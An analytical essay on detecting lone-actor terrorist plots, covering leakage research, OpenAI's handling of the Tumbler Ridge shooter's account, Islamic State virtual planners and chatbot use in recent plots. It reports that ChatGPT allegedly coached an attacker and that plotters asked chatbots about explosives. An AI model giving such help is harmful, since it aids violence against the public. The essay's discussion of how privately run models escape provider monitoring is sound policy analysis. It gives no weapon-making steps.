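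Governments could regulate the files, the machines or the act of making a weapon. New South Wales has made it a crime to possess digital blueprints for a gun without authorisation. In the United States, opponents of such restrictions argue that design files are constitutionally protected speech. Restricting the machines would burden schools, hobbyists and businesses that use them for harmless purposes. A ban on unlicensed manufacture interferes less with lawful users, but enforcing it depends on police finding out what someone is making in private.

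## Detection: how plots come to the notice of others

The last condition in the multiplication model is escaping detection, and plotters often make this less likely by talking. Leakage means revealing an intention or plan to others before an attack, deliberately or not. The term comes from research in 2000 on American school violence, which found that students gave away their thoughts beforehand through boasts, hints and threats.

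### What lone actors disclose

The best-known figures come from a 2014 study by Gill and colleagues of 119 people who had carried out or planned lone attacks. *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* (2021) summarises them. Other people knew of the plotter's commitment to an extremist ideology in 79 percent of cases. Family or friends knew that he intended to take part in terrorism in 64 percent, and someone knew details of his preparations in 58 percent.

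Of the 55 lone actors Schuurman and colleagues studied, 86 percent had voiced their convictions to others. Fifty-eight percent had led someone to think they were involved in suspicious and potentially violent activities. A third had expressed a wish to carry out an unspecified attack, and 26 percent had disclosed a specific intention, such as killing a particular person.

The second study takes 43 of its 55 cases from the first study's 119, so it doesn't independently confirm the first. Schuurman and colleagues chose those 43 for the amount of information available about their planning, which probably favours people who talked. The two studies also give very different figures for specific intentions, 64 percent and 26 percent. Because they share so many cases, much of that gap must come from how the researchers defined a specific intention.

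On average, the lone actors in the smaller sample began to voice their convictions, and then their intentions, before they began most of their practical preparations. This leakage often started months or years before the attack or arrest. Schuurman and colleagues warn that their information on timing is patchy, but if the pattern holds, other people often have plenty of time to act on what they hear.

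The authorities often fail to use that time. Almost half of the 55 had contact with them while planning or preparing, frequently over unrelated offences, and 27 percent were already suspected of involvement in terrorism. Even so, 74 percent went on to carry out an attack, although some of those attacks failed.

### Why warnings look clearer afterwards

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once we know an event happened, to see it as more predictable than it was. After an attack, relatives and reporters go back over what the attacker said, and remarks that seemed like bluster at the time look like obvious warnings. They don't go back over the remarks of the many people who said similar things and never hurt anyone.

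A comparison group of people who did not attack helps to correct for this. In 2014 the psychologist Reid Meloy and colleagues compared school shooters with other students who had caused concern. Of the eight warning behaviours they looked for, *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* lists five as significantly more common among the shooters. Leakage is not one of them. This may be because students often cause concern by what they say, so both groups would have included many who leaked. But threat assessors face the same problem, since they usually hear about a person only after that person has said something alarming.

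The value of a disclosure as a warning depends on how much more common it is among plotters than among everyone else:

odds of a plot after the disclosure = odds before it × (share of plotters who disclose ÷ share of others who disclose)

Suppose 100,000 people hold extreme views and 100 of them will plan an attack. The table uses the disclosure rates from the sample of 55 for the plotters and invented rates for the other 99,900.

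| Disclosure | Plotters who make it | Others who make it (invented) | Chance that a person who makes it is a plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist convictions | 86% | 50% | 0.2% |
| Wish to carry out an unspecified attack | 33% | 1% | 3% |
| Specific intention | 26% | 0.1% | 21% |

In this example, voicing extremist convictions is only weak evidence that someone is plotting an attack, and anyone who acts on it alone will accuse hundreds of harmless people for every plotter. Announcing a specific target is a serious warning, but about three quarters of plotters never do so, so anyone who waits for an announcement will miss most plots.

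Schuurman and colleagues recommend looking for signs of capability as well as intention, since many people make threats but few also acquire the means to carry them out. They don't claim that this solves the problem of false alarms. This approach also does little to expose people like Breivik and Kaczynski, who were among the most dangerous attackers and disclosed little.

### Who hears what

A disclosure stops a plot only if the listener takes it seriously and tells someone who can act, so it matters who the listener is. *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* examines this using the court records of 31 people convicted in the United States of planning, carrying out or facilitating attacks inspired by Islamic State between 2014 and 2019. It divides these disclosures, which it calls leakage, into support for the cause, violent intent and specifics of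 a plan.

Plotters expressed support mostly in writing, online and to the general public. They were more likely to reveal intent and specifics by speaking to people they believed were fellow sympathisers. Similarly, 71 percent of those in Schuurman and colleagues' sample who disclosed a specific intention did so offline. Someone who monitors public posts will therefore see mostly expressions of support, which are the least useful statements for identifying who will attack.

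Some of the supposed sympathisers worked for the government. The study found significant relationships between leakage, conversations with undercover FBI agents and whether the plotter launched his attack. It's hard to say which caused which, because a person who talks openly attracts agents, and agents encourage him to talk. Court records also give more detail about what a defendant told an agent than about what he told his brother.

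### Does seeking contact expose a plotter?

If plotters expose themselves by looking for like-minded people, those who look online should fail more often, since they can't easily tell who they are talking to. Joe Whittaker's 2021 study of 231 Islamic State-inspired offenders in the United States found that those who had radicalised online did fail more often than others, and he concluded that using the internet may hinder a terrorist. Most of the 231 also had offline contacts, so the study did not compare people who operated entirely online with people who never used the internet.

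Other explanations fit the same result. People who radicalise online may be less capable, or have fewer friends who can help them. The FBI was also looking for Islamic State supporters online in those years, so it would have found more of the plotters there who had little chance of success, including some who would never have acted. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart using samples that include only people who were caught. A 2025 study of 44 minors arrested in Europe has this limitation, because it leaves out any minors who escaped notice.

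In the PIRUS-Plots regression, each additional extremist contact was associated with higher odds of using a weapon. This is consistent with contact being dangerous for a plotter, because the regression controls for whether an informant knew of the plot, which sharply reduced the odds of success. It therefore estimates the benefit of contacts without counting one of the main ways they harm a plotter. A plotter may gain from trusted friends but risks meeting an informant when approaching strangers.

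In Nesser's figures, single actors escaped detection about twice as often as groups, which also suggests that dealing with other people is risky. Seeking contact probably exposes plotters, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the online group's higher failure rate this explains.

### Two opposed effects of an AI advisor

An AI advisor could make a plotter harder to detect by replacing people who might report the plot. Someone who wants approval, feedback or an answer to a question can get it from a chatbot instead of from a friend who might be alarmed or a stranger who might be an informant. Chail confided in his chatbot almost three weeks before he went to Windsor, and no one who could have reported him took part in the conversation.

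The same conversations can also make a plotter easier to detect, because they create a written record that the chatbot's provider can review. Plotters tend to reveal their most telling details in speech, which usually leaves no record. If they typed those details into a chatbot instead, the provider could see them, while someone monitoring public posts would not.

Which effect is larger depends on what happens to the record. Suppose that the people around plotters expose 40 percent of them, and that this share drops to 30 percent when chatbots replace some of those people. To keep the undetected share from rising above the original 60 percent, the provider would have to bring at least one in seven of the remaining 70 percent to the attention of police in time.

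A provider can stop a plotter only if several steps succeed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of plotters reveal enough in their conversations, automated systems flag 80 percent of those, reviewers refer half of the flagged cases to police, and police act in time in half of the cases they receive. The provider stops 10 percent of plotters, and 63 percent go undetected, slightly more than before chatbots existed. If reviewers referred every flagged plotter and nothing else changed, the provider would stop 20 percent and 56 percent would go undetected. In this example, the company's referral policy determines whether chatbots raise or lower the share of plotters who go undetected.

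### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. Six of the victims died at the local secondary school. A company whose product she used had noticed her eight months earlier.

Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that an automated system had detected Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". When the authorities named her after the attack, the company discovered her second account and gave that information to investigators.

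The flagged conversations involved gun violence, but the public has not seen the messages. British Columbia's attorney general said in September that OpenAI had refused to give them to the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province's privacy commissioner is also investigating and ordered OpenAI to produce certain documents. The company has asked a court to review that order (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

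Families, survivors, the school district and the province have brought 41 lawsuits against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. Witnesses to the Tumbler Ridge shooting filed 30 of them in early September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for leaving mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

The plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the account thought Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. The province alleges that company leaders rejected the review team's advice and that one phone call could have prevented the attack. No court has tested these claims.

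OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia because they concern the province's police, mental health care, gun regulation and schools. On 18 November it asked the judge to dismiss all the cases (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). It argues that it had no duty to warn the police and that the American constitution protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. It also wants thousands of the shooter's messages kept sealed.

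The dispute over a duty to warn is partly about an analogy with therapists. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, cites a California case that established a duty for psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. The analogy fits what the company knew better than it fits the company's relationship with the user. A therapist usually knows a patient's history and can ask more questions before deciding whether to break confidence, while a reviewer sees only what the user has typed.

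The two accounts of the decision in June 2025 may conflict less than they seem to. The company's standard, as quoted in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026), requires a risk of serious harm to be both credible and imminent. A reviewer could believe that a threat was credible while a manager correctly concluded that nothing showed it was imminent. If lone actors usually start talking months before they attack, a rule that requires imminence will exclude many disclosures that leave plenty of time to intervene. But early disclosures are also the kind that harmless people are most likely to make.

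A call to the police might or might not have saved anyone. They would have had to identify the user, take the threat seriously and find a lawful way to reduce a danger that lasted another eight months. But they could have spoken to her family or checked whether she had access to guns, which OpenAI could not. OpenAI instead closed the account, after which it could no longer see what she did on that account.

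The lawsuits about referral do not settle what the chatbot told the shooter. In late September, media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached her, which would be a different failure from not reporting her. Prime Minister Mark Carney responded that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

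### How referral rules have changed

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa two weeks after the attack and threatened to legislate if the company did not change its practices, The Logic reported. Two days later, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referring accounts in the preceding months. A case could now qualify even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. She wrote that under the new rules the company would have referred the account it closed in June 2025.

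The letter also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the automated systems' thresholds. In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether to refer it (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Unpublished's *Why Forcing AI Companies to Report Violent Threats Might Be a Mistake* adds that Altman agreed to re-examine past cases.

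These commitments are voluntary, and the public has little means of checking them. OpenAI's page *Trust & transparency* reports that governments made 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026, up from 10 in the previous six months, and 146 requests for the content of users' conversations or other data, up from 75. But these figures don't show how often OpenAI approached the police on its own initiative, which is the number that matters for plots nobody else has noticed.

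Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, would require operators of regulated chatbots to describe their criteria for notifying police, "if any", and to state how many notifications they made. Because of the words "if any", a company could apparently comply by disclosing that it has no such criteria. The published version of a company's disclosure would omit the circumstances of each case. The bill's listed duties for chatbots do not include notifying police, although the government could add measures by regulation.

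Another provision more directly addresses chatbots replacing human contact. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation at once and direct him to a crisis service where he can talk to a person. If he calls, this could put him back in touch with someone able to judge the danger. But he might have revealed more if the conversation had continued uninterrupted.

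The bill is not yet law. On 5 December, MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and would consider amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it can decide which changes to accept.

### False alarms and privacy

A company with hundreds of millions of users will receive a huge number of messages about violence from people who pose no danger, because users write crime fiction, ask about the news, discuss wars and express anger. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes training ChatGPT to distinguish such messages from threats and real planning. Even a very accurate system would make many mistakes at this scale.

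Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, 100 of whom are planning attacks. Its automated system flags 80 of the 100, along with one in 10,000 of the others, or about 50,000 people. Reviewers then refer to the police three quarters of the flagged plotters, or 60 people, and 1 percent of the other flagged users, or 500 people.

With a lower threshold, reviewers would refer more plotters and more innocent people to police. If they referred 90 percent of the flagged plotters and 5 percent of the innocents, police would receive 72 real cases and 2,500 false ones. That is 12 more plotters and 2,000 more innocent people, or about 167 for each additional plotter. Some people would accept that trade if each plotter might kill several people and a false alarm meant only a brief, polite visit. But a visit from armed police can be dangerous, especially for someone in a mental health crisis, and many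 weak referrals could delay the response to a strong one.

Geist, a Canadian law professor, opposes lower thresholds for reporting. He argues that a duty to report private conversations would encourage companies to watch their users more closely. If the principle applied to every service that handles what people write, it would also cover emails, text messages and stored documents. He thinks governments should first require companies to publish their policies and the number of reports they make, and set common standards if those policies prove too strict. He judges OpenAI mainly by whether it followed a sound process, though he agrees that, in hindsight, reporting the account would have been better.

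In The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, said that Canada could require companies to notify police of threats, but she called reporting every suspicion "just not workable". She pointed out that each AI company currently sets its own policy. The same message could therefore lead to a police visit or to nothing, depending on which chatbot the user sent it to.

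Unpublished also objects that reviewers work from fragments of language without knowing a person's real circumstances. This is a good reason for a company not to decide by itself that someone is dangerous, but a weaker reason not to consult the police, who may already have the missing information, such as an earlier complaint from a relative. A company could also ask someone with clinical training to assess an ambiguous case before giving the police a name.

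Privacy also affects detection because people may say less if they expect a company to report what they say. Some angry or suicidal people may stop talking about how they feel, including some who might have calmed down after a good reply or followed a suggestion to call for help. Plotters may also fall silent, and the provider would then lose some of the records that make detection possible. No study has measured either effect among people who were considering an attack.

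### Models without a provider's view

An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how it is used. When a person runs one on his own computer, no provider can flag a conversation, review it or refer it to the police. The model can still replace people who would have reported the user, but it creates no record that anyone else sees in time to prevent the attack. Police may find the conversations on his computer afterward and use them to help convict him.

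In the earlier example, people expose 30 percent of plotters who use a chatbot. If the provider stops none of the rest, 70 percent go undetected, compared with 60 percent without chatbots. Attacks would then rise by about a sixth if nothing else changed. The true increase could be much smaller, because a person using a private model may still talk to his family, post online or behave strangely while he prepares.

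Laws like Bill C-34 can do little about privately run models, because they impose duties on the operators of services, and a privately run model has no operator except its user. Strict referral rules might push some wary plotters towards private models, though the rules would also catch careless plotters who stay with mainstream services. The lone actors in the 2018 study were mostly careless, since only about a quarter took any measures to keep their plans secret. When a plotter does run a model privately, relatives, friends and colleagues are still the people most likely to notice something wrong.

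## Plots coached from a distance by human planners

Some attackers had an advisor they could message at any hour years before chatbots could fill that role. From 2014 the Islamic State, then at its height in Syria and Iraq, used virtual planners, members who coached attackers in other countries through online messages. Anwar al-Awlaki, an al-Qaeda preacher in Yemen, had earlier emailed several Western extremists and helped at least one of them plot an attack, but the Islamic State did this much more often. Its planners are the closest precedent for an AI advisor because most of their help was in words.

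### What the planners offered

The best-known English-language planner was Junaid Hussain, a British hacker who had moved to Syria. He coached Munir Abdulkader, a young man in Ohio who at first wanted to join the Islamic State abroad. Hussain persuaded him to attack at home instead, chose a target and encouraged him after his first visit to a shooting range. Several other recruits turned to domestic attacks after they failed to travel or decided it was too risky. In the multiplication model, planners who redirect such people increase N, the number who intend an attack, and also strengthen their persistence.

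Some planners also provided contacts and money. Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani arranged for Mohamed Bailor Jalloh, a former National Guard soldier in Virginia, to receive $700, and introduced him to a supposed accomplice who was actually an FBI informant. Police arrested Jalloh after he tried to get a weapon. In India, planners spent 17 months trying to get a small group to commit any violence. They arranged for materials and weapons, but the weapons were unusable and the group couldn't follow the instructions. Police, who had been listening to their calls, then arrested the group.

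Encouragement didn't always work. In 2014 Hussain and a colleague asked Abdul Raheem Ali-Skelton, a Minnesota man who had been debating with Islamic State members online, to carry out an attack, but he refused.

### How many plots they coached

Estimates differ partly because researchers disagree about how much contact amounts to coaching. In *Islamic State's Virtually Planned Terror Plots*, Zammit counts a plot only if it involved sustained online communication with an Islamic State operative who gave encouragement, instructions or advice. He excludes plots in which an attacker had trained or fought with the group, since these involve more than remote help.

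| Place and period | Coached plots | All plots linked to or inspired by the Islamic State | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, January 2014 to October 2016 | 16 to 19 | 38 | 42 to 50% |
| United States, March 2014 to March 2017 | 8 | 38 | 21% |
| Australia, January 2014 to December 2017 | 5 | 19 | 26% |

The European figures come from *Jihadi Terrorism in Europe* (2016), in which Nesser, Stenersen and Oftedal found online instruction in 19 plots. Zammit counts 16, leaving out three that involved people who had fought abroad. Seamus Hughes and Alexander Meleagrou-Hitchens, then at George Washington University, compiled the American figures from court records. Their full count of 14 cases, involving 19 people, includes six that were not attack plots, such as attempts to travel to Syria.

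Cragin and Weil (2018), in *“Virtual Planners” in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations*, counted 51 coached plots worldwide between 2014 and 2017, 17 of them in the West. Zammit thinks 17 is too low, because Europe, the United States and Australia together had at least 29 in those years. If Cragin and Weil were right about the 34 plots elsewhere, the worldwide total would be at least 63. Yet Dass (2024), in *Islamic State-Khorasan Province’s Virtual Planning*, counts only 57 for the longer period from 2014 to 2020.

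Zammit originally counted six such plots in Australia, but removed one when a court revealed that both of the plotter's overseas contacts were undercover police officers.

### Game changer or failure?

In 2017 Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens called virtual planning a game changer. They argued that planners gave isolated sympathisers reassurance and a sense of comradeship. They also argued that the method required few resources from the Islamic State and let it claim attacks it had barely helped with. They acknowledged that the planners' influence was hard to measure.

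The political scientist John Mueller disagreed later that year. He argued that a coach thousands of miles away could neither judge a recruit's abilities nor make up for his failings, that the advice was often poor, and that police could easily join the conversation. He examined seven of the eight American plots. None killed anyone except the plotters, and in five an informant or undercover FBI agent was also in contact with the recruit.

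Emanuel Lutchman, a mentally ill man with no job or money, fits Mueller's description closely. Al-Sudani encouraged him to attack people in Rochester, New York, on New Year's Eve 2015. Lutchman's three accomplices all worked for the FBI and paid for his weapon. Police arrested him the day before the planned attack. Like other sting operations, the case provides a lot of evidence about detection but little about how useful a coach can be.

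Coaches also had little control over what recruits did. Usaamah Rahim, in Boston, had chosen a target with Hussain's help but grew impatient and decided to attack police officers instead. Officers who had him under surveillance shot him dead when he came at them with a knife. In Garland, Texas, two gunmen reached an exhibition of cartoons of Muhammad, where a police officer guarding it killed both within seconds. One of the gunmen had exchanged 109 messages with someone overseas that day, but the FBI could not read them, so the coach's contribution remains unknown.

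*Which Australian terrorist plots have been directly connected to Islamic State* (Zammit, 2018) found that plotters often misjudged who was advising them. Two men in Sydney planned an attack while in contact with a recruiter in Syria called Rahman, who apparently hoped to defect and was passing on information that reached Australian police. A judge later said the men would have attacked within hours if police had not arrested them. They seem to have needed little encouragement or technical advice from Rahman, so contacting him probably harmed their plot more than it helped. By October 2018, Australia had suffered six violent attacks in the Islamic State's name, and none of them came from the five coached plots. These numbers are too small to show that coaching reduced a plot's chances of success, but there is no sign in them that it improved those chances.

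The worldwide record also looks poor. Dass reports that 89 percent of the 57 plots he studied failed, which leaves about six that succeeded. Cragin and Weil found that coached plots were less likely to kill than either self-started plots or those the Islamic State directed centrally.

Coaching may look less effective than it was because two kinds of evidence are missing. Someone who plans alone and gives up may leave no record, whereas a coached plotter leaves messages that investigators can find on someone else's phone. Records of failed plots are therefore more complete for coached plotters than for solo ones. When an attacker dies after using encrypted messages, investigators may never learn that he had a coach, and may classify a successful coached attack as self-started.

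### The coached attacks that killed people

Mueller's standard for a successful plot is too strict. The only clear success by that standard was the murder of an 85-year-old priest by two teenagers in Normandy in July 2016. Rachid Kassim, a French planner linked to that attack, was also suspected of influencing an earlier attacker, who killed two people at a police officer's home near Paris. Mueller did not discuss the April 2017 attack in Stockholm, in which Rakhmat Akhilov drove a truck into a crowd and killed five people. According to Dass, two Islamic State planners had guided Akhilov through messaging apps. Outside Europe, a coached attack in Jakarta killed four people in January 2016.

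Mueller's argument is stronger for Amedy Coulibaly, who killed five people in Paris in January 2015. Coulibaly received instructions by email, but he had belonged to an established jihadist network and had little need for coaching. There is also little public evidence that coaching shaped the truck attack on a Berlin Christmas market in December 2016, although the attacker had contacts in the Islamic State.

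Dass points out that most of the coached attacks that succeeded used simple means such as knives and vehicles. This supports Mueller's view that planners rarely turned incapable people into capable ones. Mueller also wrote that an order to go out and stab somebody might motivate a recruit but was hardly a substantive contribution. But for a simple attack, motivation may be the only contribution that matters.

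Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens are therefore more convincing about persistence, while Mueller is more convincing about skill. Neither side could show how many of the coached attackers would have gone ahead without coaching.

Later plots by Islamic State Khorasan Province, the group's affiliate in Afghanistan, do not settle the dispute. Dass cites a count of at least 15 plots abroad, nine of them at a very advanced stage. Some follow the older pattern. In December 2023, for example, Kyrgyz authorities stopped two 16-year-olds preparing an attack and found instructions and messages from recruiters on their phones.

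In the far deadlier attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, four men killed more than 130 people. One of them said in an interrogation video that a preacher had recruited him online and offered him money, though a statement made in custody is weak evidence. The attackers also seem to have belonged to a wider network, and Russian forces later found weapons and explosives at sites linked to it. Dass concludes that virtual planning often can't produce large attacks without people and supplies on the ground, so the Moscow attack is a poor guide to what one person with a remote advisor could do.

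The United States had warned Russia that an attack was possible, but a general warning may not be enough to identify the attackers or protect the right place.

### The Anzac Day plot

In early 2015 Sevdet Besim, an 18-year-old from Melbourne, planned to kill a police officer during the commemorations on Anzac Day, 25 April, when Australia remembers its war dead. A 14-year-old boy coached him. Besim's friend Numan Haider had died the previous September after stabbing two officers. *Sevdet Besim sentenced for Anzac Day terror plot*, an account by Australia's federal prosecutors (CDPP), describes Haider's death as the catalyst. Besim had also wanted to fight in Syria, but the authorities had cancelled his passport.

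According to Zammit, an Australian member of the Islamic State then advised Besim to attack at home and put him in touch with someone in Britain. Besim believed this contact was a married man with a child. According to the Supreme Court of Victoria, he had also been told, falsely, that the contact was an influential religious figure.

Besim and the British boy coaching him exchanged more than 3,000 messages over nine days in March, or more than 330 a day, according to Channel 4 News' *Anzac Day terror plot British teenager given life sentence* (2015). *The Role of Virtual Planners in the 2015 Anzac Day Terror Plot* (2017) divides the coaching into help with choosing a target, preparing, maintaining commitment and gaining publicity. The boy had no known experience of such attacks, so he had little expertise to offer, but he gave Besim constant attention and seemed to have authority.

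It is hard to tell how much Besim's resolve depended on the boy. Besim had pledged allegiance to the Islamic State early that year and began searching for information about the commemorations in February, the month before he contacted the boy. The coaching therefore probably strengthened and shaped an intention he already had. The judge who first sentenced Besim relied on a single passage in one message to find a "reasonable possibility" that he would not have gone through with the attack. An appeal court later raised his sentence from 10 years to 14, mainly because what he had planned was so serious.

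Police Professional's *‘Encryption’ terrorist plotted to behead police officers during parade of honour* reports that a court in Manchester heard a more alarming assessment, that the plot would in all probability have succeeded if British police had not got into the boy's phone and alerted Australia. The boy's coaching may have kept the plot alive, but his phone also exposed it. Police arrested Besim a week before Anzac Day, while he was still preparing.

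Recruiters had coached the boy too. The High Court of Justice's *RXG v Ministry of Justice & Ors* (2019) quotes the sentencing judge as saying that experienced recruiters had groomed him online, then started to use him to carry out their wishes. Through him, a few recruiters could reach an attacker on the other side of the world whom the boy had never met.

### The Sydney aircraft plot

The Islamic State's plot against an airliner in 2017 is the hardest test of Mueller's argument, because the planners supplied parts as well as guidance. That January, Tarek Khayat, who was fighting for the group in Syria, drew two of his brothers in Sydney, Khaled and Mahmoud, into a plot to bomb a flight carrying about 400 people. A second planner, whom the Australian courts called the Controller, gave most of the technical advice. Danish journalists have identified him as Basil Hassan, a trained engineer.

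The planners had a partly built bomb sent to Sydney. The Controller then talked Khaled through the remaining work and commented on photographs of his progress. The brothers intended Amer, a third brother in Sydney, to carry the bomb onto the plane without knowing what it was.

On 15 July they took the bomb to the airport, where an airline employee told Amer that he had too much hand luggage. She did not suspect a bomb, but Khaled, afraid that someone would find it, took it away, and Amer flew without it. Khaled then lied to the Controller, blaming Amer for the failure and hiding his own part in it. The judge who sentenced Khaled concluded that he had lied to protect himself.

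The plotters turned to other weapons, which Khaled would have to make himself. He had already abandoned one attempt because it seemed too difficult and dangerous. He tried to make another weapon on 29 July, but forensic tests later showed that he had failed. Police arrested the brothers about an hour after that attempt, three days after a foreign intelligence service warned Australia. Khaled received 40 years in prison and Mahmoud 36.

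The planners eased several limits at once. The parts gave the brothers access to a weapon and reduced the skill they needed, and the Controller's advice helped them finish the weapon. Tarek knew that his brothers really supported the Islamic State, so the planners could avoid the strangers and informants who had ruined other plots. The brothers went undetected for six months.

Other limits remained. Khaled's lack of skill stopped him when the planners could offer only instructions. At the airport he lost his nerve, and the Controller couldn't see what had happened or make him try again. The target was also well protected. Australian police tested a replica of the bomb at several airports, and security found it every time, so the attack would probably have failed even if Khaled had left the bomb in the luggage. Preparations for a different attack later ended because they were detected.

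Writing before the trials, Mueller treated the plot as another series of blunders. The court evidence shows that it came closer to completion than most coached plots. The evidence also supports Mueller's point about control, because the most capable planner known to have advised an Australian plot depended on a man who lied to him.

Few later plots followed this model. In 2018 a planner in Syria reportedly sent two bombs to a supposed supporter in Lebanon who was an intelligence agent. The Islamic State was losing its territory and many of its planners by then, so the rarity of such plots may reflect the group's decline as much as the difficulty of the method.

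### How an AI advisor differs from a human planner

| | Human planner | AI advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Sometimes constant, but ends if the planner dies or is caught | Any hour, for as long as the user has access |
| Number of users | A few recruits at a time | Millions |
| Technical competence | Ranges from a trained engineer to a 14-year-old | Broad, but can contain mistakes a novice won't notice |
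| Loyalty | Usually to the armed group, sometimes to the police | None to the cause, and developers train most models to refuse |
| Materials | Can send money and occasionally parts | Cannot supply them itself |
| Exposure to informants | High, especially when recruits contact strangers | No other person in the conversation, though a provider may review it |

The Anzac Day plot suggests a coach can matter without being an expert. A chatbot can keep up hundreds of messages a day more easily than a schoolboy can, but it may lack authority. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens thought planners gained credibility from living in Islamic State territory, and Besim thought he was talking to a religious figure. Someone who knows he is talking to software may value its approval less, although Chail's attachment to his chatbot companion shows this isn't true of everyone.

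Human planners also sought out sympathisers, asked them to attack and redirected people who had wanted to do something else. Most chatbots respond only after the user writes and have no cause of their own to advance, so a chatbot is less likely than a committed recruiter to add to N, though it could still encourage someone who already has a plan.

In the Sydney plot, Khaled sent photographs and received expert comments on them, which is close to what a chatbot that accepts images can offer. With that help he could finish a weapon that others had mostly built, but he could not make one himself. An AI advisor would not have an organisation in Turkey to post the parts. Software that can shop online might place an order, but it would face the same sellers and legal controls as its user. An AI advisor would also rely on the user's account of events, which may be as false as Khaled's.

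The planners' vulnerability is a much poorer guide to the effects of AI assistance. Dass attributes the sharp fall in coached plots after 2016 partly to the deaths of key planners. Hussain's group had only about a dozen members, so a few airstrikes could remove much of its experience. A chatbot doesn't depend on a small group of people who can be killed. A company can change its model's behaviour for every user at once, but it can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

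Infiltration also caused many human-coached plots to fail, and a chatbot user largely avoids it, so the planners' 89 percent failure rate can't be used to estimate how often plots with AI advice would fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of plotters without a coach could complete an attack if nobody intervened, and that 70 percent of these would escape detection. Then 21 percent of plotters without a coach would complete an attack.

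A human planner might double the first figure to 60 percent but attract so much attention that only 20 percent of plotters escape detection, in which case 12 percent attack. An AI advisor that gave half as much help would raise the first figure only to 45 percent. But if 60 percent of those plotters escaped detection, 27 percent would attack, more than twice the share with a human planner. If the provider's monitoring cut the share who escaped detection below about 47 percent, however, plotters who used the advisor would attack less often than those with no coach.

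## What chatbots contributed to known plots

Since the start of 2025, chatbots have appeared in a growing number of police files and court cases about planned attacks. These records often show what plotters asked, but give much less evidence of whether the answers changed what happened.

### Two collections of cases

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI since the beginning of 2025. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026, analyses twelve violent plots that had support from chatbots. It covers only Europe and North America, and it examines whether AI played a part in preparing attacks, leaving out the widespread use of AI for propaganda.

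*AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), by the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, reports more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an "operational assistant". The cases involved at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. This count is broader because it includes mass violence without a political cause as well as terrorism and violent extremism, so the two totals don't conflict. Neither total measures how often plotters use chatbots.

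A case can enter either collection only if somebody finds evidence of AI use and makes it public. Broekaert and Clarke point out that many foiled plots never become public and that researchers rarely see the full investigation of a successful one. Both collections therefore probably miss cases.

Dependence on chat records can also make a plot look more advanced than it was. In April 2025, Vienna police arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State supporter on suspicion of planning to attack the Israeli embassy and a mosque. According to Broekaert and Clarke, investigators found only conversations with ChatGPT that mixed violent fantasies with questions about explosives, and no imminent plot. A few years earlier, he might have kept his fantasies to himself and never come to anyone's attention.

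The number of plots involving chatbots should also rise as more people use chatbots, even if chatbots make nobody more dangerous. Suppose 100 people plot attacks each year, and the share who consult a chatbot while planning goes from 5 to 30 percent because chatbots have become more popular in general. The number of AI-assisted plots would rise sixfold, but the number of attacks would stay the same. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, warned that it would take careful analysis to tell this kind of increase from a real gain in what terrorists can do.

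### What would have happened without AI

A death is linked to AI if the attacker used AI while preparing. AI contributed to that death only if the victim would probably have survived had the attacker relied on other sources. For a single attack, the contribution is

deaths that occurred − deaths expected from the same person without AI

A tracker of linked deaths adds up the deaths in attacks linked to AI, but doesn't subtract those that would have happened without it. Suppose there are three such attacks. The first kills ten people and would have killed ten anyway. The second kills four people instead of two. In the third, bad advice from AI leads a man who would have killed three people with a simple method to attempt an attack he can't carry out, and nobody dies. The tracker would count 14 deaths, although 15 people would have died without AI.

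The second term is always an estimate. Information from a chatbot made the difference only if the attacker lacked it, the chatbot supplied it correctly, he was unlikely to get it elsewhere, and the result depended on it. If the chances of these four conditions, each given the ones before, were 50, 60, 30 and 50 percent (invented numbers), the chance that the information mattered would be 4.5 percent. A log full of alarming questions can therefore be weak evidence that the chatbot had an effect.

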